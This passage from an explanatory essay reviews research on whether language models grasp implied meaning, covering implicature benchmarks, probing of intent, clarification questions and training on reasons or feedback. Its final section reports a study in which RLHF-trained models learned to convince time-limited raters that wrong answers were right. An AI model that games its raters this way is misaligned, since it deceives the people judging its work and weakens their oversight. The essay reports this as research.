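A year later, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested much larger models on implicatures that amount to yes or no. In one example, which is nearly the party exchange, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and Juan says "I have to work". The researchers added "which means no" to one copy of the exchange and "which means yes" to another, and counted the model as right if it gave the first copy the higher probability. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method is a fair test of base models, which are bad at following instructions. For two chatbots whose probabilities were not available, they looked at the written answer instead. They used 600 exchanges, each in six different wordings.

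| System | Training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B | base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot | further training on dialogue | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Cohere Command 52B | post-trained on varied instructions | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | post-trained | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| People | | 86.2% | |

BlenderBot was trained on the kind of data Li was writing about, and it scored barely above chance. It was also far smaller than GPT-3, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training on dialogue. The two Cohere models are a fairer comparison, because the developers made one by training the other further. That post-training added 10 points when the prompt included five examples but only 2 when it included none.

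Those examples probably did not teach the models anything about implicature, because scores did not fall when Ruis and colleagues replaced the answers in them with random ones for two of the models. The examples seem to make it clear that the next word should be "yes" or "no". Some of the base models' failure on the plain version may therefore have occurred because the task was unclear without examples.

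GPT-4 scored 86.5 percent, matching the average person, when prompted to write out its reasoning before answering. In one exchange that models kept getting wrong, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong in all six wordings without written reasoning, but in only one when it wrote its reasoning out.

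Ruis and colleagues concluded that this ability had not yet emerged from large-scale base training alone. They extended a straight line through GPT-3's results and estimated that a base model of its kind would need 642 billion parameters to match people. Newer base models soon made that conclusion outdated. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on these models without worked examples. OLMo-2, an open model whose training data are public, scored 71.7 percent with 7 billion parameters and 75.5 percent with 32 billion. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 63.8 percent, while GPT-3, nearly 300 times as large, had scored 57.7 percent.

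The newer models were trained on far more text, 36 trillion words and word fragments in Qwen3's case, and Yu and colleagues think that the amount and quality of text explain much of the gain. Two other things may have contributed. The exchanges have been public since 2020, so some of them may have been in the training text. Developers also often mix question-and-answer material into the later stages of base training, so a 2025 base model does not imitate ordinary writing quite as purely as GPT-3 did. It still learns by imitation, since nobody has rewarded its answers. A score of 75.5 percent is about 11 points below people's and 25 above chance, and a system that had learned only what people say, and nothing about what they leave out, should not score that far above chance.

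### The same model before and after post-training

Yes-or-no questions test whether a model understands what a reply means, but not whether it understands why the speaker chose those words. Yu and colleagues built a second test around pairs of replies that convey the same answer in different ways. In one example, two coworkers are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other could reply, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one of the replies and when someone would prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the pairs and reference explanations, and three annotators trained in linguistics had to approve each one. GPT-4.1 then graded the models' explanations against the references.

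Because OLMo's developers publish the model at each stage of training, the researchers could compare the same model before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference tuning. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model beat its fine-tuned version in 26.9 percent of comparisons and its preference-tuned version in only 10.8 percent. The largest OLMo base model, however, beat its fine-tuned version in 56.7 percent of comparisons, though like the others it lost to its preference-tuned version.

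It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from a better grasp of the speaker. Preference tuning rewards answers that readers like, and the grader was in effect a reader choosing between answers. A base model might understand why someone would joke about the gym but lose because its explanation rambled. The grades agreed fairly well with those of two trained annotators, but annotators may also prefer a well-organised paragraph. Size mattered as well. A Llama base model with 70 billion parameters won 66 percent of comparisons with a much smaller base model trained on the same text, a result that post-training can't explain.

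### Where current models match people

In *PILAPS*, the newest broad comparison, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight post-trained models in English and Mandarin. They took some questions from short scenarios that researchers had written for the purpose, and others from television dialogue. The figures in the table are for English. "Flouting a maxim" means openly breaking one of Grice's rules to get something across, for instance by changing the subject.

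| Task | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to mislead | 100% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Indirect requests and hints | 96.7% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Yes-or-no implicatures | 85.8% | 65.8% | 64.9% |
| Flouted maxims, written scenarios | 98.3% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Flouted maxims, sitcom dialogue | 86.7% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Jokes, sitcom dialogue | 78.3% | 61.7% | 26.7% |

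Indirect requests in simple scenarios are no longer hard for any of these three models. The questions about attempts to mislead are the closest to a test of inference about beliefs, because the model has to work out what the speaker wants someone else to believe. Gemini got all of them right in English and 95 percent in Mandarin, though there were only 20 such questions in each language.

The yes-or-no implicatures come from the same collection that Ruis and colleagues used. Gemini scored 85.8 percent, within half a point of the average person's score in 2022, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Models may have little room left to improve, because some of the remaining errors reflect ambiguous exchanges and wrong labels in the collection. The low scores are harder to interpret. DeepSeek scored 65.8 percent, nearly ten points below a Qwen model with 4 billion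 parameters that did worse than DeepSeek on every other English task. This suggests that the forced choice between yes and no measures something besides the grasp of implicature.

Sitcom dialogue was harder for every model. Cao and colleagues took the English examples from *The Big Bang Theory* and replaced the characters' names so that models could not easily rely on memory of the scripts. They also asked ten native speakers of each language the same questions. Literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of the people's. Asking a model to reason about the speaker's state of mind before answering reduced that share, while asking it simply to reason step by step slightly raised it.

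Other recent studies report human-level scores for some models. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), GPT-4o's interpretations closely matched people's across three classes of implicature, although results varied considerably among the five models tested. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), prompts based on Grice's theory raised every model's score and brought GPT-4o's above the human average. A short prompt probably could not have taught a model all the background it needed to interpret the remarks. More likely, the model had already learned it but did not apply it until prompted.

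### Could surface cues explain the scores?

A model might pass these tests without inferring anything. Replies that begin "I have to" nearly always mean no, so a model could classify Juan's answer without reading Esther's question. Ruis and colleagues checked their collection for words that give away the answer and found none, but they could not rule out subtler patterns.

People use such patterns too, as when A takes B's mention of an exam as a refusal. A cue becomes a problem when the learner keeps relying on it in situations where it fails. If Esther had asked whether Juan was going into the office on Saturday, "I have to work" would have meant yes. A good control therefore uses the same words in a different situation.

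*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests whether models can tell what a speaker means by a question, using 300 everyday questions. When a stern father asks his daughter, who is playing a computer game, "Have you done your homework?", he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks classmates the same thing, the student is admitting to not having done it. For each situation, the model chooses among five readings. Each reading is plausible for that question in some setting, so the wording alone can't give away the answer, and guessing gets 20 percent. On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65 percent and GPT-5 62 percent, compared with 88 percent for people. Asking the models for a written explanation first made little difference.

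All three models scored far above chance, so they were using the situation. The gap between their scores and people's is probably smaller than it looks. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models had disagreed with the annotators on them, which lowers the models' scores. They also kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so a human score computed from those same answers cannot fall below 80 percent.

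The models sometimes read too much into a remark. In one test item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to come down. People understood this as a request to lower the volume, but a model chose an apology for overlooking the child's love of music. In their errors on sitcom dialogue, the models read too little into what was said, so a single bias towards literal meaning doesn't explain both kinds of mistake. The models seem to have learned that people often mean more than they say, but not to recognise reliably when they do.

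### Reading a sender's intent inside the network

A model's answers reveal only what reaches its output. To find out what information a network has computed on the way, researchers use a linear probe. As a network reads a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. The researcher collects these lists for messages of two known kinds and looks for a fixed set of weights and a constant *b* such that the sum

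$$z = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \cdots + w_n h_n + b$$

is positive for one kind and negative for the other. Suppose there were only two numbers, typically (2, 1) for the first kind and (−1, 3) for the second. With weights of 1 and −0.5 and no constant, the sums are 1.5 and −2.5, so the sign tells the two apart. The researcher then tries the same weights on new messages. A weighted sum is too simple to work out what a sender wants, so if the probe succeeds, the network has probably done that work already.

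In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used probes to look for a sender's intent. In each pair of messages, the sender shares something they made, and both messages end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message, the sender first says that they rarely share what they make but are proud of this one, so they want recognition. In the other, they first ask the reader to be blunt about the flaws, so they want an evaluation.

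Kwon's controls address several ways a probe can succeed for bad reasons. The probe reads the network's state at the end of the message, where the wording is identical, and Kwon tested it only on phrasings it had not met in training. Under these conditions, a classifier that counted words got 48 percent, no better than guessing, and probes trained on shuffled labels got at most 61 percent. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the probe scored 74 percent at the sixth layer and 100 percent at the twenty-fourth. A giveaway word would not explain that rise, because it would have been just as detectable at the sixth layer. Probes on five more models also scored 100 percent at their best layers, with four model families represented in all.

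Kwon then ran the probe on two base models, the versions of Qwen and Llama from before post-training, and it was right 99 percent of the time on both. Andreas had predicted that systems trained only on text would come to represent such states, and these models did so before any training with rewards. But the senders had nearly stated what they wanted, such as bluntness, so the result doesn't show that the models grasp what speakers leave unsaid.

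In Kwon's harder version, the message doesn't state the wish. It says either that the birdhouse is a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests that the sender would welcome appreciation, or that it is going into a portfolio, which suggests that the sender would welcome criticism. Probes on the six post-trained models scored 87 to 95 percent, compared with 65 percent for counting words. Because birthdays are also warmer than portfolios, Kwon checked whether the probe was just detecting warmth by training it on warm messages and testing it on neutral ones. It scored 63 to 83 percent, still better than chance. The unstated wish is therefore partly readable in post-trained models, but the 99 percent figure for base models doesn't apply to unstated wishes.

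The models' replies did not always reflect what the probe could detect. When the sender wanted only recognition, three of the six models offered unrequested feedback in 35 to 43 percent of their replies, and the other three in 7 to 18 percent. Kwon then took a direction from a probe of this kind and added it to the model's internal state while it was writing, a technique known as steering. In the three weaker models, the share of replies that respected the sender's wish rose from 57–65 percent to 85–98 percent. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect in the two models where Kwon tried them.

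Steering is better evidence than probing that the information affects the model's behaviour, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. But on the two weaker Qwen models, steering also reduced criticism for people who had asked for it, from 77 to 7 percent of replies on one and from 80 to 12 percent on the other. Plain instructions worked about as well as steering. Telling the smaller Qwen what the sender wanted raised its score from 65 to 93 percent, while telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45 percent.

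Kwon compares this with *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, which found that models could infer what a character believed but often failed to apply that inference. The two results complicate Li's fifth step, because a bad reply is normally the only evidence a user has that a model missed the point, and in these cases the model had computed the point but still replied badly.

### Guessing where a person would ask

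A can't infer whether B's exam is in the morning, but A can ask. People often do this, and in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often models do. They used 300 written conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or persuading another. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and asked it to write the next message. GPT-4 then classified both the person's messages and GPT-3.5's. The figures are for the emotional support conversations.

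| What the message does | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Only acknowledges what the other person said | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Asks what the other person meant | 3.1% | 0% |

Across all three settings, the model's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than people's to do any of these things. The model also asked questions at different times than people did. Prompting it to ask more raised follow-up questions to 42.3 percent, well above the human rate, but hardly improved the timing.

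To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues post-trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning did not change how closely the timing of its questions and acknowledgements matched people's, but preference tuning made the match steadily worse. In the preference data, 18.4 percent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8 percent of the preferred ones, so the model was learning to ask fewer questions. The preferences in that dataset were synthetic, but models tuned on real human feedback showed similar declines. In Yu and colleagues' test, the same stage of training had produced the best explanations of what speakers intend, so post-training can improve a model's ability to explain a remark while making it worse at noticing when it should check what the speaker meant.

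The same pattern appears in the logs of deployed chatbots. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to bookings in which a person played the assistant. Chatbot users asked for or gave clarification in 6 percent of their turns, and the chatbots did so in 2 percent. Users asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots. In 45 percent of their turns, the chatbots supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for, which is a way of covering several possible meanings without finding out which is right.

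The comparison with users is a little unfair, since the person who wants something has more to follow up. The people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns. But things went wrong more often with the chatbots. Users corrected them in 18 percent of their turns, and corrected the human assistants in only 3 percent. Part of this difference must be because bookings are simpler than most of what people ask of a chatbot. One failure also made another more likely. In the ChatGPT logs, 12 percent of opening messages already showed signs of an earlier misunderstanding, and a turn that showed such signs had a 30 percent chance of being followed by another.

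Shaikh and colleagues used the ChatGPT logs to build a test of 1,740 opening requests, some of which, such as "I need to remove a heart", call for a question before an answer. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23 percent, below the 33 percent expected from random behaviour. They handled almost all the clear requests correctly but asked a question in only about 2 percent of the cases that called for one. The standard is debatable, because a program decided which requests needed a question by predicting how the user would continue. The test counts a direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure, although many people would be glad to get one.

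However, even a small model can produce questions at the right time if another program signals when to do so. Shaikh and colleagues used a similar program to predict trouble from the user's first message, and whenever it predicted trouble, they added an instruction to ask a question. With this addition, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 54 percent, about twice the score of the best of the others. The program was trained on the logs, where the user's next turn often shows that the first one left something out.

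## Does training on reasons or on feedback work better than copying replies?

If transcripts lack the reasons for what people say, a system should improve when its developers supply those reasons or when it can find out which replies work. Both methods often work better than plain copying, but that does not automatically support Li's argument. A person or a database can add information that the transcripts lacked, whereas a model that writes its own reasons adds none, since it has only its training and the text in front of it. If its own reasons improve its replies, copying had already taught it something it was failing to use.

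### Writing common sense into the training

Early attempts used ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts like "doctors work in hospitals". In 2017, Tom Young and colleagues built a system that chose replies from a list of candidates. It picked the right reply more often when it could also look up the message's words in ConceptNet.

Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation*, used the ConceptNet database to select transcripts instead. They kept a dialogue if ConceptNet linked a word in one line to a word in the next. For example, if one person wants to find a doctor and the other asks whether they need a specialist, the lines are linked because ConceptNet lists a specialist as a type of doctor. Between 53 and 73 percent of the dialogues in three existing collections passed this test. The researchers also paid people to write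 25,000 new conversations between friends about everyday events such as getting a raise, with each writer playing both friends. Raters gave replies from GPT-2 models trained on this material 6.9 out of 10 for common sense, compared with 4.8 for models trained on other dialogues and 9.2 for people.

The model was still learning by imitation. It saw more conversations in which people relied on knowledge such as the fact that a specialist is a doctor, but nobody told it those facts. Familiarity may explain part of the gain, because the test dialogues came from the same mixture of selected and newly written conversations as the training data. Even so, the result suggests that some of the failures blamed on copying come from developers' choice of conversations to copy.

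In *Think Before You Speak* (2022), Pei Zhou and other colleagues trained models to first write out the common-sense knowledge that a conversation leaves unsaid and then reply. After B's remark about the exam, a model might write that exams need preparation and then reply "Good luck with the revision". The researchers made the training examples by matching dialogues with facts in ConceptNet. Annotators found the replies more informative and specific than those of models trained to reply directly, and judged about 85 percent of the stated knowledge sensible and relevant.

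For *Reflect, Not Reflex* (2022), much the same group asked people to write down what the two speakers could take for granted, and collected 9,000 replies that each built on one such inference. Raters judged most of these replies sensible, specific and interesting, but said the same of fewer than half of the replies in existing collections. When the group prompted GPT-3 to think about this common ground before replying, it produced 30 percent more high-quality replies. As with the prompts based on Grice's theory, the model had probably already learned the background but did not use it when it replied immediately.

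### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

ConceptNet covers only a small part of what people leave unsaid, and paying people to write down the rest would never end, as Garfinkel's students discovered. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, has a language model propose the missing thoughts itself, for any text:

1. At each point in a passage, the model writes a short thought, with markers to open and close it.
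2. It predicts the next words both with the thought and without it.
3. A small additional network decides how much weight the prediction with the thought should get.
4. Training makes a thought more likely if it raised the probability of the words that actually followed by more than the model's other thoughts at that point did.

Suppose the passage is the party exchange and the next line is "Good luck, another time then". The model might assign that line a probability of 0.02 after the thought "B isn't coming", but only 0.005 after "B is changing the subject". Training then makes the model more likely to produce the first thought and less likely to produce the second.

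Zelikman and colleagues applied this to Mistral 7B, a base model, using text from mathematical web pages. Its score rose from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on questions about everyday common sense and from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on school mathematics problems, although it was not trained on either test. Using ordinary web pages raised the scores less, to 42.6 and 8.1 percent. The thoughts helped most with words that were hard to predict.

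Quiet-STaR's reward comes entirely from the recorded text, so the method is a way of imitating better. Its success supports Li's modest conclusion that pure imitation is not optimal, because the model learned more from the same text once it generated thoughts before predicting. But that success counts against the claim that text lacks the evidence for such background. The thoughts also need not resemble anything the writer had in mind, since any words that improve the prediction are rewarded.

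*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, starts from an idea close to Saba's. The researchers treat web text as the compressed result of a much longer process of human thought, and try to reconstruct that process before training on the text. In their first experiment, a stronger model wrote the thoughts behind mathematical web pages. A small model trained on the pages and the thoughts then scored 25.4 percent on a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7 percent for one trained on the same amount of raw text. The stronger model may have added its own mathematical knowledge to the thoughts, so this comparison does not show how much the pages contained.

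Their second experiment removes that problem. A model with about a billion parameters proposes several thoughts for each passage. The procedure favours thoughts that are plausible and make the passage likely, then trains the model on the passage and the chosen thoughts together. The improved model repeats the process, and it kept getting better for at least three rounds. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* extends the approach to longer stretches of text by rewarding a model for using reasoning to predict the next segment. A base model with 4 billion parameters trained this way gained 8.1 points on a graduate-level science test.

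These experiments mostly tested mathematics and science, where a missing step in a proof is the same for every reader. In a conversation, a missing reason may be specific to one person. If that reason did not affect the words, thinking longer about them cannot reveal it.

### Rewarding a guess at the speaker's state

The closest test of Li's argument on real conversation comes from user simulators, models that predict how a particular person would respond to something. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, trained such a model to state what lies behind a person's reply as well as to write the reply. They describe the person's state along six dimensions:

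- Belief: a general assumption about people or the world, such as that loyalty has to be earned.
- Goal: what the person is trying to do with the comment, such as offering support.
- Value: what the person thinks should matter, such as fairness over efficiency.
- Stance: whether the person agrees with a particular claim or subject, and how strongly.
- Emotion: a feeling, its strength and its target.
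- Communication: the tone and structure of the message.

Their data consist of 216,000 responses from 26,000 people: comments on news videos, book reviews, opinions on personal disputes from Reddit, replies to political blog posts, messages to chatbots, and business emails from the energy company Enron. For every source except the chatbot messages, a separate model wrote a profile of each person by summarising their earlier responses. The simulator, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3, receives the profile and the new post.

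During training, the simulator sometimes writes a full reply and sometimes only a state, such as the person's likely emotion. A second model, GPT-5-mini, compares several attempts with what the person really wrote and gives each a score between 0 and 1. It picks out up to three key points in the real response and judges how well the attempt matches each of them. It then subtracts a penalty *P* for content that the response doesn't support:

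$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{m_1 + \cdots + m_K}{K} - P\right)$$

Suppose a response makes two points. An attempt that matches them at 0.8 and 0.4 averages 0.6, and a 0.2 penalty for adding an unsupported claim lowers its score to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different developer, scored the replies in the final test. The table shows their average scores across the six sources, multiplied by 100.

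| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Copying people's replies | 6.5 |
| Copying replies together with invented thoughts | 8.6 |
| Rewards for matching replies, without separate states | 10.3–10.4 |
| HumanLM: rewards for matching states and replies | 13.2 |

Training the model to copy replies made it worse than giving it no further training. Wu and colleagues found that it learned people's tone well, but its replies were too long and often took the opposite side. On the Reddit disputes, it scored 22.7 for stance, compared with 38.8 for the model without further training and 49.9 for HumanLM. Its developers had already put the model through extensive imitation and post-training, so the result shows that copying these particular comments damaged it, but not that it could have done without the earlier imitation.

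GPT-5-mini wrote the invented thoughts after seeing each real reply, so they were explanations made up to fit it. Copying them recovered some of the loss but did not return the model to its starting level. Adding reasons to the transcripts and imitating the result was therefore not enough, at least with reasons of this quality. Rewarding the model's own guesses produced the larger gain.

Imitation scores low partly because the score measures how many individuals' opinions a simulator matches. Unless the profiles show who will disagree, a simulator that reproduces how often people disagree will match fewer individuals than one that always gives the most common opinion. Rewarding matches therefore pushes a model towards the most common opinion. Such a model would be less useful to a company that wanted to know how many customers will object.

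HumanLM also did better on a measure that involves no judge, the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. It scored 45.7, against 42.5 for the model that reasoned before replying but had no further training. Wu and colleagues do not report the imitators' scores on that measure. For messages to chatbots, though, rewards without separate states scored 11.4 on the six dimensions, slightly above HumanLM's 10.8. Copying also scored higher than no further training on those messages, at 9.9 against 7.6.

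To test the simulator on new people, Wu and colleagues asked 111 paid participants to answer questions about themselves and then respond to a Reddit post. Each participant compared their own response with three simulated ones. HumanLM's was the most similar for 41.4 percent of them, compared with 30.6 percent for the model without further training and 27.9 percent for the one rewarded without separate states. Three equally good simulators would each win about a third of the time, so this is a modest lead. The study included no simulator trained by plain imitation, so it doesn't show that people prefer HumanLM to a copy. (The conference abstract of *HumanLM* gives the number of participants as 37, and neither version explains the difference.)

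More importantly for Li's argument, nobody observed the 26,000 people's reasons. The judge inferred each state from the response, so the reward can only teach reasons that show in the words. Suppose B mentions the exam but is really avoiding the host. A simulator that guesses "wants to study" would score well, while the correct guess, "dislikes the host", would lose points because the judge penalises assumptions that the response doesn't support. This trains HumanLM to find the reason that a reader would most naturally assume.

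In the study of 111 people, participants described the stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and style behind their own responses, in at least ten words each. Wu and colleagues report no comparison between these descriptions and the states the model generated. Such a comparison would have been the first direct evidence on the question, although people's accounts of their own reasons can also be mistaken.

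Other developers avoid the problem by deciding the reasons in advance. *UserLM-R1* (2026) gives a simulated user a role and a goal for each scenario, such as bargaining for a better deal, and uses rewards to train the model to write a rationale before each message. The reason behind the message is known because someone assigned it. But the customer is invented, so the method can produce simulated users who act for reasons without showing why real users act as they do.

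### What Li's imitation baseline copied

Li had tested learning from feedback years before these simulators. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that later became a chapter of Li's dissertation. A scripted teacher tells a bot a very short story, such as this one: Mary went to the hallway, John moved to the bathroom and Mary travelled to the kitchen. The teacher then asks where Mary is. If the bot answers correctly, the teacher says so, and in half of these cases also gives a reward. If the bot is wrong, the teacher tells it the right answer.

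The bot starts with random settings. In each of six rounds, it answers a new set of questions and trains on the results. Its accuracy rose from 74 percent after the first round to 98 percent after the sixth with a method called reward-based imitation, but stayed between 22 and 24 percent with plain imitation.

The baseline almost certainly didn't copy people, so this result doesn't show that copying people fails. Li and colleagues never specify what it copied. They took the method from an earlier experiment on the same stories, and *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) describes imitation in that experiment as copying an expert student. An expert would have been a much better model. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) reports that a bot that copied an expert's answers scored 100 percent. The bot scored 22 percent when the student it copied was right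 only 10 percent or 1 percent of the time and the teacher responded as in Li's experiment.

That is nearly the same as Li's baseline, so the baseline was presumably copying the bot's own answers, right or wrong. This would also explain why it never improved, since in each round it learned to repeat the previous version's answers. Reward-based imitation trains the same way but keeps only the answers that earned a reward. The experiment therefore compares copying everything with copying what worked, and shows that choosing good examples makes a large difference. *Teaching Machines to Converse* notes that training on the correct answers reaches 100 percent on these stories.

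Weston's results also include surprising support for imitation. When the student was right half the time, a bot that copied every answer scored 90 percent. The student's mistakes were scattered at random over the wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common one for any given kind of story. A learner that picks up the most common answer can therefore do better than the person it copies. This fails when people share the same mistake, or when each has a private reason for a different answer.

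### Learning from the other person's next line

Li and Weston also tried a method that needs no rewards. Forward prediction trains the bot to predict what the teacher will say after hearing the student's answer. From the story and the question, the bot first gives each possible answer *a* a probability *p*ₐ of being correct. It represents each answer by a list of numbers *y*ₐ, and marks the answer that the student actually gave by adding another list, β:

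$$o = \sum_a p_a\,(y_a + \beta\,[a = \text{answer given}])$$

The square brackets equal 1 for the answer given and 0 for the others. Suppose the bot gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.02. The sum *o* then includes 0.9β if the student said "kitchen", but only 0.02β if the student said "bedroom". The bot predicts the teacher's reply from *o*, so it can learn to treat a large share of β as a sign that approval is likely. If the bot gave every answer the same probability, the share of β would be the same for right and wrong answers, and the bot could not tell which reply was coming. It therefore has to learn the right answers to predict the teacher well. After training, the developers remove the last stage and read off the bot's own answer.

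In a version of the task without rewards, forward prediction scored 98 percent or more, however often the student was wrong. Reward-based imitation, which needs rewards to choose which answers to copy, scored between 20 and 29 percent. Weston's students followed a fixed script, so the bot never spoke during training and learned from records of someone else being corrected.

Weston's distinction between imitation and forward prediction bears on Li's fourth step, that an imitator has only the transcripts to learn from. Imitation copies the person answering, while forward prediction predicts how the other person will respond to the answer. A language model trained on whole conversations does both, because it has to predict every line. Transcripts contain many replies such as "no, I meant Thursday" or "good luck, then", which show how the listener understood the previous line. They therefore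 already include some of the feedback that imitation supposedly lacks, though Weston's bot had a part designed to use it and an ordinary language model does not.

Forward prediction, like training on transcripts, can fail when nearly all the replies are the same. If the student is almost always wrong and the teacher only says so, a bot can predict "no" every time without learning any answers. Li and colleagues had the opposite problem. Once their bot answered nearly everything correctly, the teacher nearly always approved, and the bot could predict approval without using the question. Its accuracy went from 100 percent in the third round to 30 in the fourth, back to 100 in the fifth and down to 29 in the sixth. Training equally on each kind of reply kept the accuracy at 97 percent or above.

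Weston varied what the teacher said after a wrong answer, which lets us compare an explanation with a simple correction. The table shows the accuracy of forward prediction on the short stories and on questions about films when the student was right only 1 percent of the time.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Stories | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Only says that it is wrong | 30% | 24% |
| Gives the right answer | 99% | 58% |
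| Gives a hint, such as "they are downstairs" | 66% | 42% |
| States a fact that shows why it is wrong | 100% | 33% |

Training on explanations worked as well as training on answers for the stories, but much worse for the films. "No, because John moved to the bathroom" contains the answer and little else. A statement that a film starred three actors contains the answer among several other names, and the bot has to work out which one the question was about. A reason helps only if the learner can connect it to the case. These explanations give reasons why an answer is wrong, which are easier to state than the reasons why a person said something.

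Feedback from human teachers gave a similar result on a harder task. Li and colleagues first trained a bot to copy the correct answers to 1,000 questions about films. Paid workers then commented in their own words on its answers to 10,000 more. One wrote, "Remember the question asked for a genre not name." When trained only to copy answers, the bot was right 33.3 percent of the time. Training it to predict the comments as well raised this to 43.1 percent, and adding a reward for every correct answer raised it only to 44.1 percent.

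### Learning when to ask

None of this helps when the bot needs a fact that nobody has mentioned. Another chapter of *Teaching Machines to Converse* lets the bot ask for it. In one task, the bot's database lacks the fact it needs, and it can say that it doesn't know and ask for the answer. A person replies, the conversation moves on, and the original question later returns. The better of two designs, trained only on such conversations with people, was right 79.7 percent of the time when it could ask in both training and the test. Adding simulated conversations to the training raised this to 82.5 percent. Without them, the same design was right 30.8 percent of the time when it could ask in neither, and 13.7 percent when it could ask only in training, as if it had come to depend on help.

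Asking questions is tiresome for the other person, so Li also attached a penalty to each question and trained bots with rewards to decide when to ask. As the penalty rose, all the bots asked less, but those that were worse at understanding the teacher kept asking for longer because they gained more from the replies. The preference tuning that Shaikh and colleagues studied, by contrast, made models worse at timing their questions. In Li's task, the reward depended on whether the bot was right in the end, so a useful question gained more reward than it lost, whereas a rater who compares single replies never sees how the question would have been answered.

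### Experience and its starting point

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that future systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years. They say that human data are running out in areas such as mathematics and programming, and that a system trained on them cannot discover what people don't yet know. They want rewards to depend on what happens after an action rather than on an expert's opinion of it beforehand. To judge a cake recipe, for example, a system would ask someone who had eaten the cake rather than someone who had only read the recipe.

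AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million of its own, keeping what a proof checker accepted. This example supports the case for training on feedback, but the system would have had far more trouble finding its first successes without human proofs to imitate.

Conversation needs such a start even more. Li's bot could begin at random because the stories mention only a handful of places, so a random guess is sometimes right. A ten-word reply drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10⁴⁰ possibilities, and almost none of them make sense. A system that began this way would almost never earn a reward. Copying people rules out nearly all of these possibilities, and the system can then learn from rewards which of the remaining replies are better. So far, reinforcement learning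 in conversation has built on imitation rather than replacing it.

The system Silver and Sutton propose can create evidence by acting, which no transcript can do. Suppose 100 people decline a party with identical messages about an exam, but only 80 have one and the other 20 are avoiding the host. A week later the host's assistant invites all 100 again, and 70 percent of those who had exams accept, while everyone avoiding the host declines. This time the refusals come from 24 people who had exams and 20 who are avoiding the host, so the chance that any one of these 44 is avoiding the host has risen from 20 to 45 percent. After a third invitation with the same pattern, it is 74 percent.

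An imitator could learn the same thing from a record of all three invitations. But most records stop after the first, and only the assistant can ask again. Rewarding it for predicting who will come gives it an incentive to tell the two groups apart. However, a learner learns about reasons from rewards only as far as different reasons call for different actions. The assistant would not have to learn what the host had done, or even that dislike was the cause, because a rule that people who refuse twice seldom come would earn the same reward.

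### What pleases the rater

Most chatbots do not get rewards of this kind for their conversation. In preference tuning, people often judge a reply within minutes and without knowing what happened next. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, found that a model trained on such rewards became better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks themselves. When people had limited time to check, they accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24.1 percent on questions about long passages and 18.3 percent on programming problems.

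The model had learned something about why raters approve of an answer, while Li was concerned with why a speaker gives it. These reasons are the same when the rater can check what made the reply right. A program that runs the model's code can check this, and so can Li's scripted teacher, who knows where Mary is.

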